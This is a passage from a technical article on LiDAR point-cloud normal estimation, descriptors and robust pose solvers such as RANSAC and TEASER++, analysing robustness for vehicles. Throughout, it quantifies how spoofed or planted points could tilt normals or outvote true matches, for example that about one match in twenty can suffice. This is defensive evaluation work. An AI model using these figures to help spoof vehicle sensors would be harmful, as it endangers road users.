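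The circle is a favourable case, though. Points on a real wall fill the whole disc, so their spread in each direction is only n/4, and seven false points at height 1 are then enough against 20 true ones. False points that lie off the axis also tilt the normal well before it flips. If they all sit at sideways distance a and height h, the tilt θ follows from

tan 2θ = 2kah / (n/2 + k(a² − h²)), where k = nm/(n + m).

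When a = h = 0.7, which places the false points just inside the neighbourhood radius, one false point tilts the normal of the 20-point circle by 2.7 degrees, five tilt it by 10.7 degrees and ten by 16.6 degrees. If the 20 points fill a disc instead, five false points tilt the normal by about 19 degrees.

Ordinary noise does less harm if the neighbourhood is large enough. With the 2 cm scatter of the bare wall in Oxford and 20 points on a circle of 20 cm radius, the normal's tilt about each axis has a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 degrees. Halving the radius at the same density leaves five points and raises the standard deviation to 7.2 degrees. A range error shared by all the points barely affects the normal because it moves the whole patch.

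PCA also does not determine the sign of the normal, since a plane has two sides. For a single LiDAR scan, the software can turn every normal towards the sensor. Doing this for a map merged from many positions requires a record of where each point was seen from.

### Fixed radius or nearest neighbours

A fixed radius limits how far away a false point can be, but it doesn't guarantee enough true points to fit a plane. On the wall at 50 m, a 20 cm radius contains only one true point. Taking the k nearest points solves that problem by widening the neighbourhood. Two dozen points on the same wall span a radius of about 1 m, which is wide enough to include a kerb or a parked bicycle.

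The k-nearest rule keeps out distant stray points wherever the surface is dense, because closer true points fill the list. Thin poles and object edges are less protected. False points close to the surface do more harm under this rule than with a fixed radius, because each one that enters the list displaces a true point. In the circle example with a list of 21 points, 11 false points at height 0.98 turn the normal by 90 degrees, provided the ten remaining true points are still evenly spread, while a fixed radius requires at least 21 false points for the same effect.

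A larger neighbourhood averages out more noise, but it also blurs shape. At a right-angled corner, a plane fitted to equal numbers of points on both walls has a normal 45 degrees from each wall's own normal. *PCPNET Learning Local Shape Properties from Raw Point Clouds* (Guerrero, Kleiman and colleagues, 2017) argues that plane fitting depends heavily on neighbourhood size, and that the best size depends on shapes and noise levels the user doesn't know in advance.

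Zhao, Le and Xi (2017), in *A novel SDASS descriptor for fully encoding the information of 3D local surface*, tested how the radius affects the accuracy of fitted axes. They used radii from 3 to 20 times the average spacing between points and counted how many axes came within 5 degrees of the truth. On noisy and thinned-out models, the count kept rising up to 20 spacings. On scans with edges where the visible surface ended, it peaked at about 6 spacings and then fell, but the fall disappeared when they excluded points near those edges. A system builder can therefore use a large radius in the interior of a surface and a smaller one near its boundary, if the software can find the boundary.

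### More robust normals

Reweighting fits a plane, gives less weight to the points far from it, and fits again. It works if the first plane is roughly right. With five false points at height 1 above the circle of 20, the first plane is level at height 0.2. The true points lie 0.2 from it and the false ones 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.5 removes all the false points and the second fit is exact. With 21 false points, the first plane is vertical and passes through all of them. Most of the true points then look like outliers, so reweighting makes the error worse.

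Voting does not depend on a first fit. Boulch and Marlet (2016), in *Deep Learning for Robust Normal Estimation in Unstructured Point Clouds*, draw three points at random from the 100 nearest, compute the normal of the plane through them, and record it as a vote in a 33 by 33 grid of directions. After 1,000 draws, a small neural network of the type used for images takes the grid as input and outputs the normal. If 30% of the points are false, about 34% of the triples contain only true points. On a flat surface, the votes from these triples fall close together in the grid, while the remaining votes are scattered.

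The scatter is smaller when the false points form a surface of their own, as in a spoofed wall. Ten false points on one plane give 120 consistent triples, still far fewer than the 1,140 from 20 true points. With 20 points on each plane, the two get equal support, and the vote count can't be used to tell which is real.

Boulch and Marlet tested the effect of outliers on a scanned dragon sculpture with 250,000 surface points. When they added a million random points in the box around it, the normal error rose only from 20.5 to 21.1 degrees. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the four-to-one ratio suggests, because the false points were spread throughout the box and were sparse near any one patch of surface. If the box is a cube and the surface has twice the area of one face, roughly 14 of the nearest 100 points would be false. An attacker can make that share much higher by concentrating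 points in a small window.

Their method also handles uneven density. It picks points with a probability proportional to the squared distance to their fifth-nearest neighbour, so that dense areas don't dominate the sample. A multi-scale version computes the vote grid for 50, 100 and 200 neighbours and gives the network all three. On a 2016 laptop, an aerial scan of 2.3 million points took 25 seconds with plane fitting, 423 seconds with the single-scale network and 639 seconds with the three-scale one. At those rates, a full scan of 65,536 points would take 0.7 seconds with plane fitting and 12 seconds with the single-scale network, whereas a new scan arrives every 0.1 seconds. Current hardware is faster, but before adopting the method on a vehicle it is worth checking whether the single-scale network still takes about 17 times as long as plane fitting.

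Guerrero and colleagues' network, PCPNet, takes the raw points instead. It applies the same learned functions to every point in patches of three sizes, adds up the results within each patch, and predicts the normal from the sums. Wu, Zhao and colleagues compared PCPNet with plane fitting and more recent networks, including their own, in the 2024 conference paper *CMG-Net*. The table gives the root-mean-square error in degrees for some of the methods. The noise level is a percentage of the model's size, so 1.2% of an object 5 m across would be 6 cm.

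| Method | No noise | 0.12% noise | 0.6% noise | 1.2% noise | No noise, points in stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA plane fit | 12.28 | 12.86 | 18.40 | 27.61 | 13.63 |
| PCPNet | 9.62 | 11.36 | 18.89 | 23.32 | 11.15 |
| SHS-Net | 3.95 | 8.55 | 16.13 | 21.53 | 4.91 |
| CMG-Net | 3.86 | 8.45 | 16.08 | 21.89 | 4.85 |

On clean points, learned normals are about three times as accurate as those from plane fitting, which loses the most accuracy at corners and fine detail. This advantage shrinks as noise grows. At the heaviest noise level, the best network has an error of more than 21 degrees. Fitting a curved surface instead of a plane gives an error of 27.77 degrees at that level, which is no improvement over plane fitting. Uneven density harms plane fitting much less than heavy noise does.

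Wu and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to the scoring. Noise can push a point across an edge, so that its neighbours lie on a different face, but the test still compares the estimate with the point's original normal. When they scored each point against the normal of the nearest clean point instead, the errors at 1.2% noise fell to 24.46 degrees for PCA and 16.23 for CMG-Net. CMG-Net trains on this measure, which gives it some advantage, but SHS-Net does not and still reached 16.60.

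### Reference frames

A normal fixes one direction, but many descriptors need three axes to record where each piece of surface lies in the neighbourhood and still give the same values when the sensor turns. The z-axis is usually a normal from a larger region, the x-axis is the direction of greatest spread, and the y-axis is perpendicular to both.

*Rotational Projection Statistics for 3D Local Surface Description and Object Recognition* (Guo, Sohel and colleagues, 2013) computes the scatter matrix over whole triangles of a surface mesh instead of only their corners. It weights each triangle by its area, to compensate for uneven density, and by (r − d)², where r is the neighbourhood's radius and d is the distance from the key point (the point whose neighbourhood the descriptor summarises). A triangle at 90% of the radius counts for only 1% as much as one of equal size at the centre, which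 limits the effect of clutter (surfaces of other objects inside the neighbourhood). On six models thinned to half their resolution with slight noise, 83.5% of the resulting reference frames were within 10 degrees of the true orientation, compared with 43.2% for the next best method.

All frames of this kind fail on symmetrical surfaces. In the circle example, the spreads along x and y are equal, so a single off-axis false point can set the direction of the x-axis. The signs of the axes are just as fragile, because the usual rule turns each axis towards the side where most of the surface lies, and a flat wall has no such side. If noise puts the key point 2 cm in front of the wall, all its neighbours lie behind it and the z-axis points backwards, but it may point forwards in the next scan.

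Guo and colleagues deal with this by discarding key points whose two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal. On a street, that rule would exclude much of the road surface and many walls. Zhao and colleagues describe the surface relative to the z-axis alone, because the x-axis was far less repeatable in all five frames they tested.

### Spin images, FPFH, SHOT and RoPS

A spin image uses only the key point p and its normal n. For each neighbour q, it records the distance from the line through p along n, and the height along that line:

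α = √(|q − p|² − β²), β = n · (q − p).

A spin image counts a point's neighbours in a grid, often 15 by 15, according to their distance from the line along the point's normal (α) and their height along that line (β). Both coordinates depend on that one normal. A tilt of 4 degrees moves points at the rim of a flat patch by about one grid row, and a tilt of 10 degrees moves them by two or three.

Clutter adds counts to spin-image cells that would otherwise be empty. In *Radial intersection count image*, van Blokland and Theoharis (2020) explain that this distorts the statistical correlation commonly used to compare two spin images. Their alternative counts how often circles around the normal cross a surface, and its comparison method largely ignores additional surfaces. The method needs a triangle mesh, which LiDAR doesn't supply. They also note that earlier claims of clutter resistance came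 from tests with only 1 to 56 objects.

Fast point feature histograms (FPFH) need no reference frame. For the key point and each neighbour, the method computes three angles that describe how their normals lie relative to each other and to the line between them. It collects the angles in histograms, then adds a weighted average of the neighbours' own histograms. This last step is faster than using every pair of points, but it enlarges the area that a false point can affect. With a radius of 20 cm for normals and 1 m for histograms, a false point can change descriptors up to 2.2 m away.

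SHOT (signature of histograms of orientations) divides a sphere around the key point into 32 sectors. For each sector, it makes an 11-bin histogram of the cosine of the angle between the frame's z-axis and the neighbours' normals, which gives 352 numbers in total. A false point can tilt the neighbours' normals or rotate the frame, and a rotated frame puts points in the wrong sectors. With the radii above, a false point has no effect beyond 1.2 m.

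RoPS (rotational projection statistics), which Guo and colleagues introduced, uses no normals once the local reference frame is set. It rotates the neighbourhood to three angles about each of the three axes and projects each rotated copy onto three planes. It divides a rectangle around each projection into a 5 by 5 grid and reduces the cell counts to five statistics (four moments and the entropy). The descriptor therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 135 numbers.

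The rectangle is sensitive to outliers because it must enclose every point. If the true points in a side view have heights between 0 and 0.15, each of the five rows is 0.03 high and the curve of the surface is visible. One false point at 0.75 stretches each row to 0.15, and all the true points fall into the bottom row. Rotated views are affected less, but they use the same frame.

### What the descriptor evaluations show

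Most evaluations use precision and recall. The software accepts a match if the closest descriptor in the other scan is clearly closer than the second closest. Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true correspondences that the software finds.

Published assessments of SHOT seem to conflict on these measures. Guo and colleagues describe it as very robust to noise, while Zhao and colleagues report that it deteriorates sharply. Yang, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Local Geometric Feature Representations for 3D Rigid Data Matching*, tested it again, giving all nine methods the true frames so that only the descriptors could fail. The studies' designs differ in other ways too.

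| | Guo and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor radius, in point spacings | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Strongest noise, in point spacings | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reference frames | Estimated | Estimated | True frames |
| SHOT under noise | Second to RoPS in most cases | Falls sharply | Weak at first, then ahead of several others beyond 1.5 |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies tested different ranges of noise. In the study by Guo and colleagues, SHOT performed slightly better than RoPS at noise of 0.2 and 0.3 spacings but clearly worse at 0.4 and 0.5, the highest level tested. Zhao and colleagues tested noise up to twice that level and measured more of the decline in performance.

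They also tested a cause by replacing the normals in SHOT with an axis fitted over a radius of 7 spacings, compared with less than 3 for a typical normal. Precision and recall improved by a large margin, and the same change helped spin images. At constant density, the noise error of a fitted direction falls with the square of the radius, so going from 3 to 7 spacings should reduce it about fivefold. On a curved surface, the wider axis differs from the true normal, but a descriptor only requires it to be the same in both scans.

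An object recognition rate can stay at 100% while precision and recall fall steeply, for SHOT or any other descriptor. The algorithm that Guo and colleagues built around RoPS recognised every object in the synthetic scenes of the Bologna dataset. Each key point has a full reference frame, so a single match determines a pose. The algorithm groups similar poses, refines the best with ICP and checks how well the model then fits the scene. If only 1% of 1,000 matches are correct, they still give ten good poses. However, the algorithm keeps a group only if it scores at least half as much as the best group, so one correct match may not be enough. Precision and recall are more useful measures for someone who needs matches for registration.

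Each study also introduced its own descriptor and tuned it on models it then used for testing, which may have inflated the results for RoPS and SDASS. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, RoPS was among the weakest descriptors when scans overlapped only partly or other objects hid part of the surface. They conclude that density grids like those in RoPS are very sensitive to missing or additional surface. Much of the success of RoPS as a complete method may therefore come from its frame.

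No descriptor did best against every kind of damage. LoVS, which divides a cube into 9 × 9 × 9 cells and records only whether each contains a point, performed best on partial overlap, clutter and thinned-out data. On a flat patch, a filled cell holds about ten points, and its value stays the same as long as one remains. But one false point in an empty cell changes its value, and LoVS was sensitive when Yang and colleagues moved 1% to 8% of the points far off the surface. A single false point can also change the output of max pooling in PointNet.

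SHOT was very stable in that outlier test because hardly any outlier could affect a normal. Yang and colleagues moved the outliers 12 point spacings away from the surface but computed each normal from the 20 nearest points, which span only about 2.5 spacings, or about 15 cm at 10 m. With the placement errors that Sato and colleagues measured on the VLP-16, a spoofer aiming close to a wall would affect the normals in some scans but not in others. The evaluations all apply random noise or outliers or use ordinary clutter, so they don't measure the effect of deliberately placed points.

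These results also need converting before they can be applied to a vehicle. The test data are mostly scans of single objects or small groups of them, and even the set that Yang and colleagues call LiDAR Registration contains views of four models. On an Ouster scan, 2 cm of noise is about 0.3 point spacings on a wall at 10 m and less than 0.1 at 50 m, both within the tested range. At 2 m it is 1.6 point spacings, and most descriptors do badly at that level unless the software thins the points first. Density falls by a factor of 25 between 10 m and 50 m. Guo and colleagues thinned their data by a factor of at most 8 and Zhao and colleagues by 10, so only the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which went to 32, covers the difference in density between a wall at 10 m and one at 50 m.

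### Learned descriptors

A learned descriptor is a vector that a neural network computes from a neighbourhood, or patch. Training typically adjusts the network on pairs of patches until patches from the same place get similar vectors and patches from different places get dissimilar ones. 3DMatch, an early example, represents each patch as a grid of distances to the nearest surface. PPFNet starts from point pair features, the same kind of angles between normals that FPFH uses. 3DFeat-Net takes the whole cloud and learns both which points to describe and how to describe them.

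By 2019, according to Yang and colleagues, such networks had overtaken hand-designed descriptors at registering partial scans of scenes, but most were sensitive to rotation and did not generalise well to other data. A year later, Van Blokland and Theoharis added that a network might need retraining for each new environment. Sensitivity to rotation and poor generalisation are serious limits for a vehicle, which turns often and drives on unfamiliar streets. These findings are about the networks of that time, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

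Two ways of making a network rotation invariant bring back the earlier failures. A network that takes point pair features depends on PCA normals, which false points tilt. A network that first aligns the patch to a reference frame gets a differently oriented patch whenever the frame flips on a flat wall. Training on randomly rotated raw points avoids both problems, but the network then has to learn the invariance from examples. Adding noise to the training data, as Boulch and Marlet did for normals with levels up to twice the point spacing, helps with similar noise but does not ensure robustness to a compact group of false points. A tester can check this robustness by adding such groups at several distances from a surface, rotating the damaged scan, and counting how many correct matches remain for the learned descriptor and for SHOT or FPFH on the same data.

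## Estimating a pose when most matches are wrong

Descriptor matching often produces far more false matches than true ones. *TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) reports about 525 FPFH matches per scene in eight indoor scenes, of which its solver classified only 6.5% as correct on average. A solver has to sort the matches and compute the pose together, because it tests a match by checking whether it fits the pose.

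### Least squares

Suppose match i pairs point aᵢ in one scan with point bᵢ in the other. For a candidate rotation R and shift t, the residual

rᵢ = |bᵢ − R aᵢ − t|

is the distance that remains between the two points after alignment. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals, and it has a closed-form solution. The software subtracts each scan's centroid, computes the rotation from a 3 by 3 matrix of coordinate products, and picks the shift that brings the centroids together. If every match is true and the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions, this is the most likely pose.

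One bad match can ruin a least-squares pose estimate. For example, suppose a sensor that has not moved has 100 matches spread evenly on a circle of radius 10 m around it. All are correct except one, which pairs the point straight ahead with a point 50 m to its side. The estimated shift is then wrong by 50/100 = 0.5 m and the heading by 2.9 degrees, which together misplace an object 50 m ahead by about 3 m. The shift error grows in proportion to the error in the bad match, so the breakdown point of least squares with n matches is 1/n, the same as for the mean.

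### M-estimators and leverage

An M-estimator replaces the squared residual with a cost that grows more slowly. Huber's cost is r²/2 for residuals r up to a cut-off c and c(r − c/2) beyond it. The software minimises this cost by reweighting, as in the plane fits for normals. It starts from least squares and gives each match a weight of 1 if r ≤ c and c/r otherwise. With c = 6 cm, a match that is 50 m off gets a weight of about 0.001. Its influence on the estimate, which is weight times residual, cannot exceed that of a match 6 cm off.

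When estimating only a shift, this works well as long as fewer than half the matches are bad. If 10 of 100 matches are far off in the same direction, the other 90 balance their pull once the estimate is wrong by 10c/90, or 0.7 cm. With 40 bad matches, the error is 4 cm. Once the bad matches outnumber the good ones, they can move the estimate any distance.

Rotation is harder because a small turn moves distant matches a long way, which gives them more leverage. Suppose a program estimates only a car's change of heading, which is truly zero, from 19 true matches 5 m away and one false match 100 m away that is 20 m off to the side. Huber's cost limits each match's pull on the heading to c times its distance. The true matches therefore have a combined pull of at most 19 × 5 × c = 95c, which the false match can exceed with a pull of up to 100c. The Huber estimate settles at 11.4 degrees, where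 the false match fits to within 6 cm and every true match is off by 1 m. This is slightly worse than the 10.9 degrees given by plain least squares.

In regression, a single point that lies far enough out can ruin the estimate from an M-estimator of this kind, however large the sample. A LiDAR's limited range restricts how far out a point can lie, which caps its leverage. In this example, 21 true matches instead of 19 would have kept the error to about 0.65 degrees.

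With redescending M-estimators, a match's pull falls back towards zero when its residual r is large. The Geman–McClure cost gives a match the weight (c²/(c² + r²))², which is about 0.00001 for a match 1 m off when c is 6 cm. In the heading example, this cost is lowest at the correct heading but also has a local minimum at the false match, and reweighting from the least-squares answer ends up at that local minimum. A redescending estimator therefore needs a good starting pose, and all M-estimators need a value of c that suits the noise, typically a few standard deviations of it.

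### Least median and least trimmed squares

Least median of squares picks the pose with the smallest median squared residual. Least trimmed squares picks the pose that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, where h is usually just over half the number of matches. Both solve the heading example, because 19 of the 20 residuals are small at the correct heading. Their breakdown point is close to one half, even for badly placed points.

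Neither has a closed-form solution. The software computes starting poses from small random samples of matches. For least trimmed squares, it then keeps the h matches with the smallest residuals, refits the pose to them, and repeats. No step can increase the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, so the loop converges, though possibly to a local minimum.

Least median needs no noise threshold, but it makes poor use of clean data, so it is often followed by a least-squares fit to the matches it accepts. Least trimmed squares depends on h, the number of matches it fits. If h is 51 and only 40 matches are true, the fit includes at least 11 false ones. Lowering h to 10 avoids this, but then any ten false matches that agree exactly can be chosen over 90 slightly noisy true ones. Go-ICP, a global variant of ICP, similarly discards a preset share of the points. Yang and colleagues found that its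 accuracy depended heavily on that share when two scans overlapped only partly.

### RANSAC

RANSAC (random sample consensus) searches for the pose that fits the most matches. It draws three matches at random, computes a pose from them, and counts how many matches in the full set have residuals below a threshold. After many draws, it keeps the pose with the highest count and refits it to the matches within the threshold.

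The number of draws depends on the share w of true matches. Three random matches are all true with probability w³, so drawing at least one such sample with probability p takes

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − w³)

draws. At p = 0.99, this is 35 draws for 50% true matches, about 4,600 for 10%, and about 36,800 for 5%. Papers on registration, including *TEASER*, often say that RANSAC's running time grows exponentially with the outlier rate. With samples of three it actually grows as 1/w³, so halving the share of true matches requires eight times as many draws. That is still expensive: at 1% the formula gives 4.6 million.

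The formula also underestimates the number of draws needed when the matches are noisy. Three true matches that lie close together can give a pose too inaccurate to fit the other true matches. When w is unknown, the program estimates it from the largest number of matches that any pose has fit so far, so a low count prolongs the search. If 10 of 100 matches are true but the best pose fits only 4 of them, the formula gives 72,000 draws instead of 4,600. This may be why Yang and colleagues found that RANSAC typically needed more than 100,000 iterations at 90% outliers.

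RANSAC can succeed with any share of true matches, even below 50%, provided that it draws a good sample and no false pose fits more matches than the true one. The user has to set the inlier threshold and a limit on the number of draws.

### Truncated least squares and graduated non-convexity

Truncated least squares minimises

Σ min(rᵢ²/β², 1),

where β is the largest residual expected from a true match. A match beyond β costs 1 however far off it is. The difference from RANSAC is that matches within the threshold still pay for their residuals. For example, suppose that 10 of 100 matches fit one pose exactly, and 12 fit another pose with residuals of 0.95β. RANSAC prefers the pose with 12. Truncated least squares prefers the pose with 10, at a cost of 90 against 98.8.

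In their simulations, Yang and colleagues set β to 5.54 standard deviations of the noise, so that only about one true match in a million would exceed it. On real scans, β must also allow for sampling, because a LiDAR rarely hits the same physical spot twice. In *Robust Single-Parameter Point Cloud Registration using Truncated L_p Functions*, Lee, Vandewalle and Civera (2026) tuned the thresholds of several solvers for two datasets, 3DMatch (indoor depth-camera scans) and KITTI (street scans from a car). With FPFH matches, the best value for TEASER++, a fast version of TEASER, was 4 cm indoors and 45 cm on the street. The street value is over twenty times the 2 cm noise on the bare wall in Oxford.

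The cost has many local minima, and finding the lowest is NP-hard in general. Graduated non-convexity is a fast way to approach the lowest minimum. It starts with a smooth cost that has a single minimum and gradually reshapes it into the original cost. It solves a weighted least-squares problem at each stage and needs no initial pose. For the Geman–McClure cost, a match with residual r has weight (M/(M + r²))², where M starts above the largest squared residual and shrinks to c². A match that is 1 m off has a weight of 0.64 when M is 4 m² and only 0.0001 when M is 0.01 m².

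Graduated non-convexity works if its early, nearly unweighted fits leave smaller residuals on the true matches than on the false ones. In the heading example, the false match has a slightly smaller residual than the true ones from the start, so the method ends up fitting the one outlier among the 20 matches. It does much better with random outliers. When Yang and colleagues tested it on rotation alone, it was reliable up to nearly 80% outliers.

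Exact solvers are slow. *Fast globally optimal Truncated Least Squares point cloud registration* (Ivanov and Markgraf, 2025) speeds up branch and bound, a method that divides the possible poses into regions and discards every region that can't contain the best one. For each match, the solver computes the smallest and largest residual within a region. If even the smallest exceeds the threshold, the match contributes the full penalty throughout the region. If only the largest exceeds it, the solver scales the squared residual down so that it stays below the threshold. The result is an ordinary weighted least-squares problem whose minimum can't be higher than the true loss anywhere in the region. The solver discards the region if that minimum is higher than the loss of the best pose found so far.

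The solver handles 100 matches in under half a second, compared with about 200 seconds for an earlier exact solver, but only if the axis of rotation is already known. A ground vehicle could get the vertical axis from an inertial sensor, but the pose estimate would then depend on that sensor.

### Cliques of matches that preserve distances

The methods so far test matches against a pose. A method can also test them against each other, because moving a rigid scene does not change the distances within it. If two matches are true, the distance between their points must be the same in both scans, up to noise. With a noise bound of β per match, the two distances can differ by at most 2β.

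The software builds a graph with one node per match and an edge between each pair of matches that passes this test. All true matches pass it with one another, so they form a clique, a group of nodes in which every pair has an edge. The solver looks for the maximum clique, the largest such group, and discards the other matches.

A rough calculation shows why this works against random outliers. Suppose ten of 1,000 matches are true. If distances are spread evenly over 50 m and the tolerance is 10 cm, two unrelated matches pass the test by chance about 0.4% of the time. If the tests are independent, the 990 false matches contain about ten groups of three that are consistent by chance, but a group of four appears only about once in 6,000 scan pairs, so the clique of ten true matches stands out clearly. With a tolerance of 1 m, about 160 groups of four would appear in every scan pair, so more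 true matches would be needed to stand out.

Equal distances don't guarantee that a valid pose exists, because a reflection also preserves every distance and no rotation can undo it. The solver still has to fit a pose to the clique and check the residuals.

Finding the maximum clique is NP-hard too. *CLIPPER+* (Fathian and Summers, 2024) approximates it by first growing a clique greedily from well-connected nodes. If this clique has m nodes, every node in a larger clique must have at least m neighbours in that clique. The algorithm therefore repeatedly deletes nodes with fewer than m neighbours. If none remain, the first clique was the largest. Otherwise, the algorithm searches the smaller graph with a continuous optimisation method and keeps the larger of the two cliques. Fathian and Summers report that this found the true maximum in over 99% of their registration trials, including some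 where more than 99% of the matches were false.

### How TEASER works

TEASER combines truncated least squares with a clique search. It breaks the problem into smaller ones by removing unknowns:

1. It subtracts the positions of pairs of points within each scan. The differences aⱼ − aᵢ and bⱼ − bᵢ no longer depend on the shift, and their lengths don't depend on the rotation either.
2. The ratio of the two lengths is an estimate of the scale, and TEASER combines the ratios from all pairs by truncated least squares. LiDAR measures true distances, so for two LiDAR scans the scale is 1 and this step drops out.
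3. It deletes every pair whose ratio disagrees with the scale, finds the maximum clique among the pairs that remain, and discards the other matches.
4. It estimates the rotation by truncated least squares on the differences between the surviving points.
5. It applies the scale and rotation to the first scan, then estimates the shift separately along x, y and z.

Steps 2 and 5 estimate single numbers, so they are easy to solve exactly. Suppose five matches suggest shifts along x of 1.98, 2.01, 2.02, 5.3 and −7.1 m, with a noise bound of 5 cm. Each value covers an interval of 5 cm on either side. The set of overlapping intervals can change only where an interval begins or ends, so K values give at most 2K − 1 sets to check. The first three intervals overlap, and the mean of their values, 2.003 m, has a cost of 2.35, compared with at least 4 for any answer that fits just one value.

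Estimating the rotation is the slow step. The original TEASER turns it into a convex problem whose solution can also be used to prove the answer optimal, but a standard solver took about 1,200 seconds for 100 differences. TEASER++ instead uses graduated non-convexity, a faster method that is reliable here because the clique search has normally removed most outliers by then. In tests with 1,000 matches, the search brought the share of outliers below 10%.

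Ivanov and Markgraf point out that nobody has proved that finding the best solution to each part in turn gives the best overall pose, and it probably doesn't always.

### Test results from 2020 and 2026

In 2020, Yang and colleagues tested their solvers on a scanned rabbit figurine with random false matches. The table shows how each solver performed as the share of outliers rose. RANSAC appears twice because limiting its iterations gave very different results from limiting its time.

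| Solver | 100 matches, known scale | 1,000 matches, known scale | 100 matches, unknown scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Global Registration (Geman–McClure with graduated non-convexity) | Withstands 70% | Poor at 95% and above | Fails at 70% |
| RANSAC, limited iterations | Starts failing at 90% (1,000 iterations) | Poor at 95% and above (10,000 iterations) | Fails at 90% |
| RANSAC, 60 seconds | Withstands 90% | Withstands 98% | Best of the five at 90%, but slow |
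| GORE (geometric outlier removal) | Withstands 90% | Withstands 99% | Can't estimate scale |
| TEASER and TEASER++ | Withstand 90% | Withstand 99% | Fail at 90% |

TEASER++ took less than 10 milliseconds for 100 matches with known scale. It does worse when the scale is unknown because step 2 works on pairs, and a pair is useful only if both its matches are true. With 10 true matches out of 100, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs (0.9%) are useful.

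The test was easy in that the false points came from a ball of radius 5, while the figurine fitted into a cube of side 1. False matches spread over such a large volume rarely agree with each other or with the true pose.

Six years later, Lee and colleagues compared newer solvers, including their own, TLP, with TEASER++ on real scans. They used two descriptors, FPFH and the learned FCGF. The score is the share of scan pairs with a rotation error below a limit, averaged over limits from 1 to 15 degrees, so a perfect score is 1.

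| Solver | Main idea | 3DMatch score, FPFH | KITTI score, FPFH | KITTI time, FPFH | KITTI time, FCGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC²-PCR | Favours matches that share many consistent partners | 0.765 | 0.996 | 0.71 s | 0.73 s |
| TLP | Ranks matches by consistency, tries triples in that order | 0.746 | 0.997 | 0.65 s | 0.40 s |
| TCF | Filters by lengths and angles, then runs RANSAC | 0.732 | 0.995 | 0.10 s | 39 s |
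| TEASER++ | Maximum clique, then steps 4 and 5 | 0.727 | 0.996 | 1.46 s | Often over half an hour |
| PCR-99 | Tries triples of highly ranked matches first | 0.685 | 0.981 | 0.19 s | 0.18 s |
| MAC | Tries many maximal cliques instead of the largest | Out of memory | Out of memory | – | 22 s |

The top four KITTI scores differ by about one scan pair out of 555, so they don't show which solver is best. The 3DMatch scores are more informative, since the gap between TLP and TEASER++ is about 30 of 1,623 pairs. Lee and colleagues tuned the single-threshold solvers, including TLP and TEASER++, for each dataset, apparently on the same scans they used for scoring. They ran SC²-PCR and MAC with the original authors' settings, which puts those two at a disadvantage.

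The score also doesn't measure error in the shift. On a straight road, a solver that always reported no rotation would score well even if it got the forward movement wrong by several metres. Anyone choosing a solver for a vehicle should measure both rotation and shift errors.

Maximum-clique search can be very slow. TEASER++ handled FPFH matches in under 1.5 seconds, but with FCGF it took more than two hours on some indoor pairs. A likely reason is that better matches produce more edges, which makes the graph denser and harder to search. A real-time system that uses this method needs a limit on the number of matches or on the search time, and a fallback for when the search hits that limit.

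### Why 90% and 50% can both be right

In robust statistics, an estimator can tolerate bad data only up to about half of the total, yet registration papers report success when over 90% of the matches are wrong. The two results rest on different assumptions about the bad data.

The 50% limit applies to outliers that can take any value, including values that agree with one another. Suppose 50 of 100 matches fit pose A exactly and the other 50 fit pose B. Either pose could be the true one, which would make the matches for the other pose outliers. The data are the same in both cases, so a deterministic solver must be wrong in one of them.

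Claims that a method tolerates 90% or more outliers assume that the outliers don't agree with one another. Fathian and Summers state that the largest consistent set is the most likely set of true matches when outliers are "random, unbiased, and unstructured". A method can then find ten true matches among 1,000 because they are the only ten that agree.

*TEASER* proves two results about when its solver recovers the correct pose, both assuming noise-free true matches. If the outliers are in random positions, three true matches are enough, as long as their points are distinct and not in a line. If an adversary places the outliers, the proof needs at least three more true matches than false ones, so at least 52 of 100 matches must be true. It needs this margin because a false pose can fit all the false matches plus two true ones, since a rotation about the line through two points leaves both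 in place. Both results also require that the solver's chosen matches fit exactly and that the solver can prove its rotation optimal.

For example, suppose a stationary sensor produces 100 matches, some true and the rest planted to agree on a shift of 2 m. The planted matches are evenly mixed with the true ones, and noise is negligible. The table gives the shift each method returns; the correct shift is 0.

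| Method | What the user has to set | 60 true, 40 planted | 40 true, 60 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Nothing | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |
| Huber | Cut-off c (here 6 cm) | 0.04 m | 1.96 m |
| Least median of squares | Nothing | 0 | 2 m |
| Least trimmed squares | Number of matches to keep (here 51) | 0 | 2 m |
| RANSAC | Threshold and number of draws | 0 | 2 m |
| Truncated least squares | Noise bound | 0 | 2 m |
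| Graduated non-convexity | Final cut-off and how fast to approach it | 0 | 2 m |
| Maximum clique | Distance tolerance | 0 | 2 m |

With 60 planted matches, every consensus method returns the planted shift. The fit looks excellent because the 60 matches agree exactly. A better optimiser would find the same wrong shift more reliably.

An attacker needs far less than 60%, though, because the planted matches only have to outnumber the true ones. If 50 of 1,000 matches are true and the other false matches are random, 51 planted matches (5.1% of the total) are enough. A solver that survives 95% random outliers can therefore fail when an attacker controls about one match in twenty. Tests with random outliers don't reveal this weakness at any outlier rate.

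Some shortcuts may make an attack with planted matches even easier. TLP stops searching once 5% of the matches (or ten, if that is more) support a pose. If a planted group of that size comes up first, the solver may never reach a larger true group. TLP also ranks matches by how exactly they preserve distances, which favours planted matches over noisy true ones. Lee and colleagues did not test planted matches, so a system builder who adopts TLP should test them with the early stop both on and off.

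Ordinary scenes can also produce false matches that are consistent with one another. In a 3DMatch scan pair of a hotel shower, only three matches were true, but because the room is symmetric, 57 false matches fit a pose rotated by 180 degrees, and TEASER++ returned the wrong pose. On the road, a large lorry driving alongside can have a similar effect, because the matches on it all fit the lorry's motion. If they outnumber the matches on the street, the solver returns movement relative to the lorry.

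Laser spoofing could probably produce consistent points too. False points on the VLP-16 scatter by 10 cm, which typically changes the distance between two of them by no more than about 14 cm. TEASER++ would tolerate a change of 90 cm with the 45 cm threshold tuned for KITTI. The whole pattern also jumps by 35 cm between scans, but this hardly matters because neighbouring points move together. The attacker would still need the false points to have descriptors that match the right places in the other scan.

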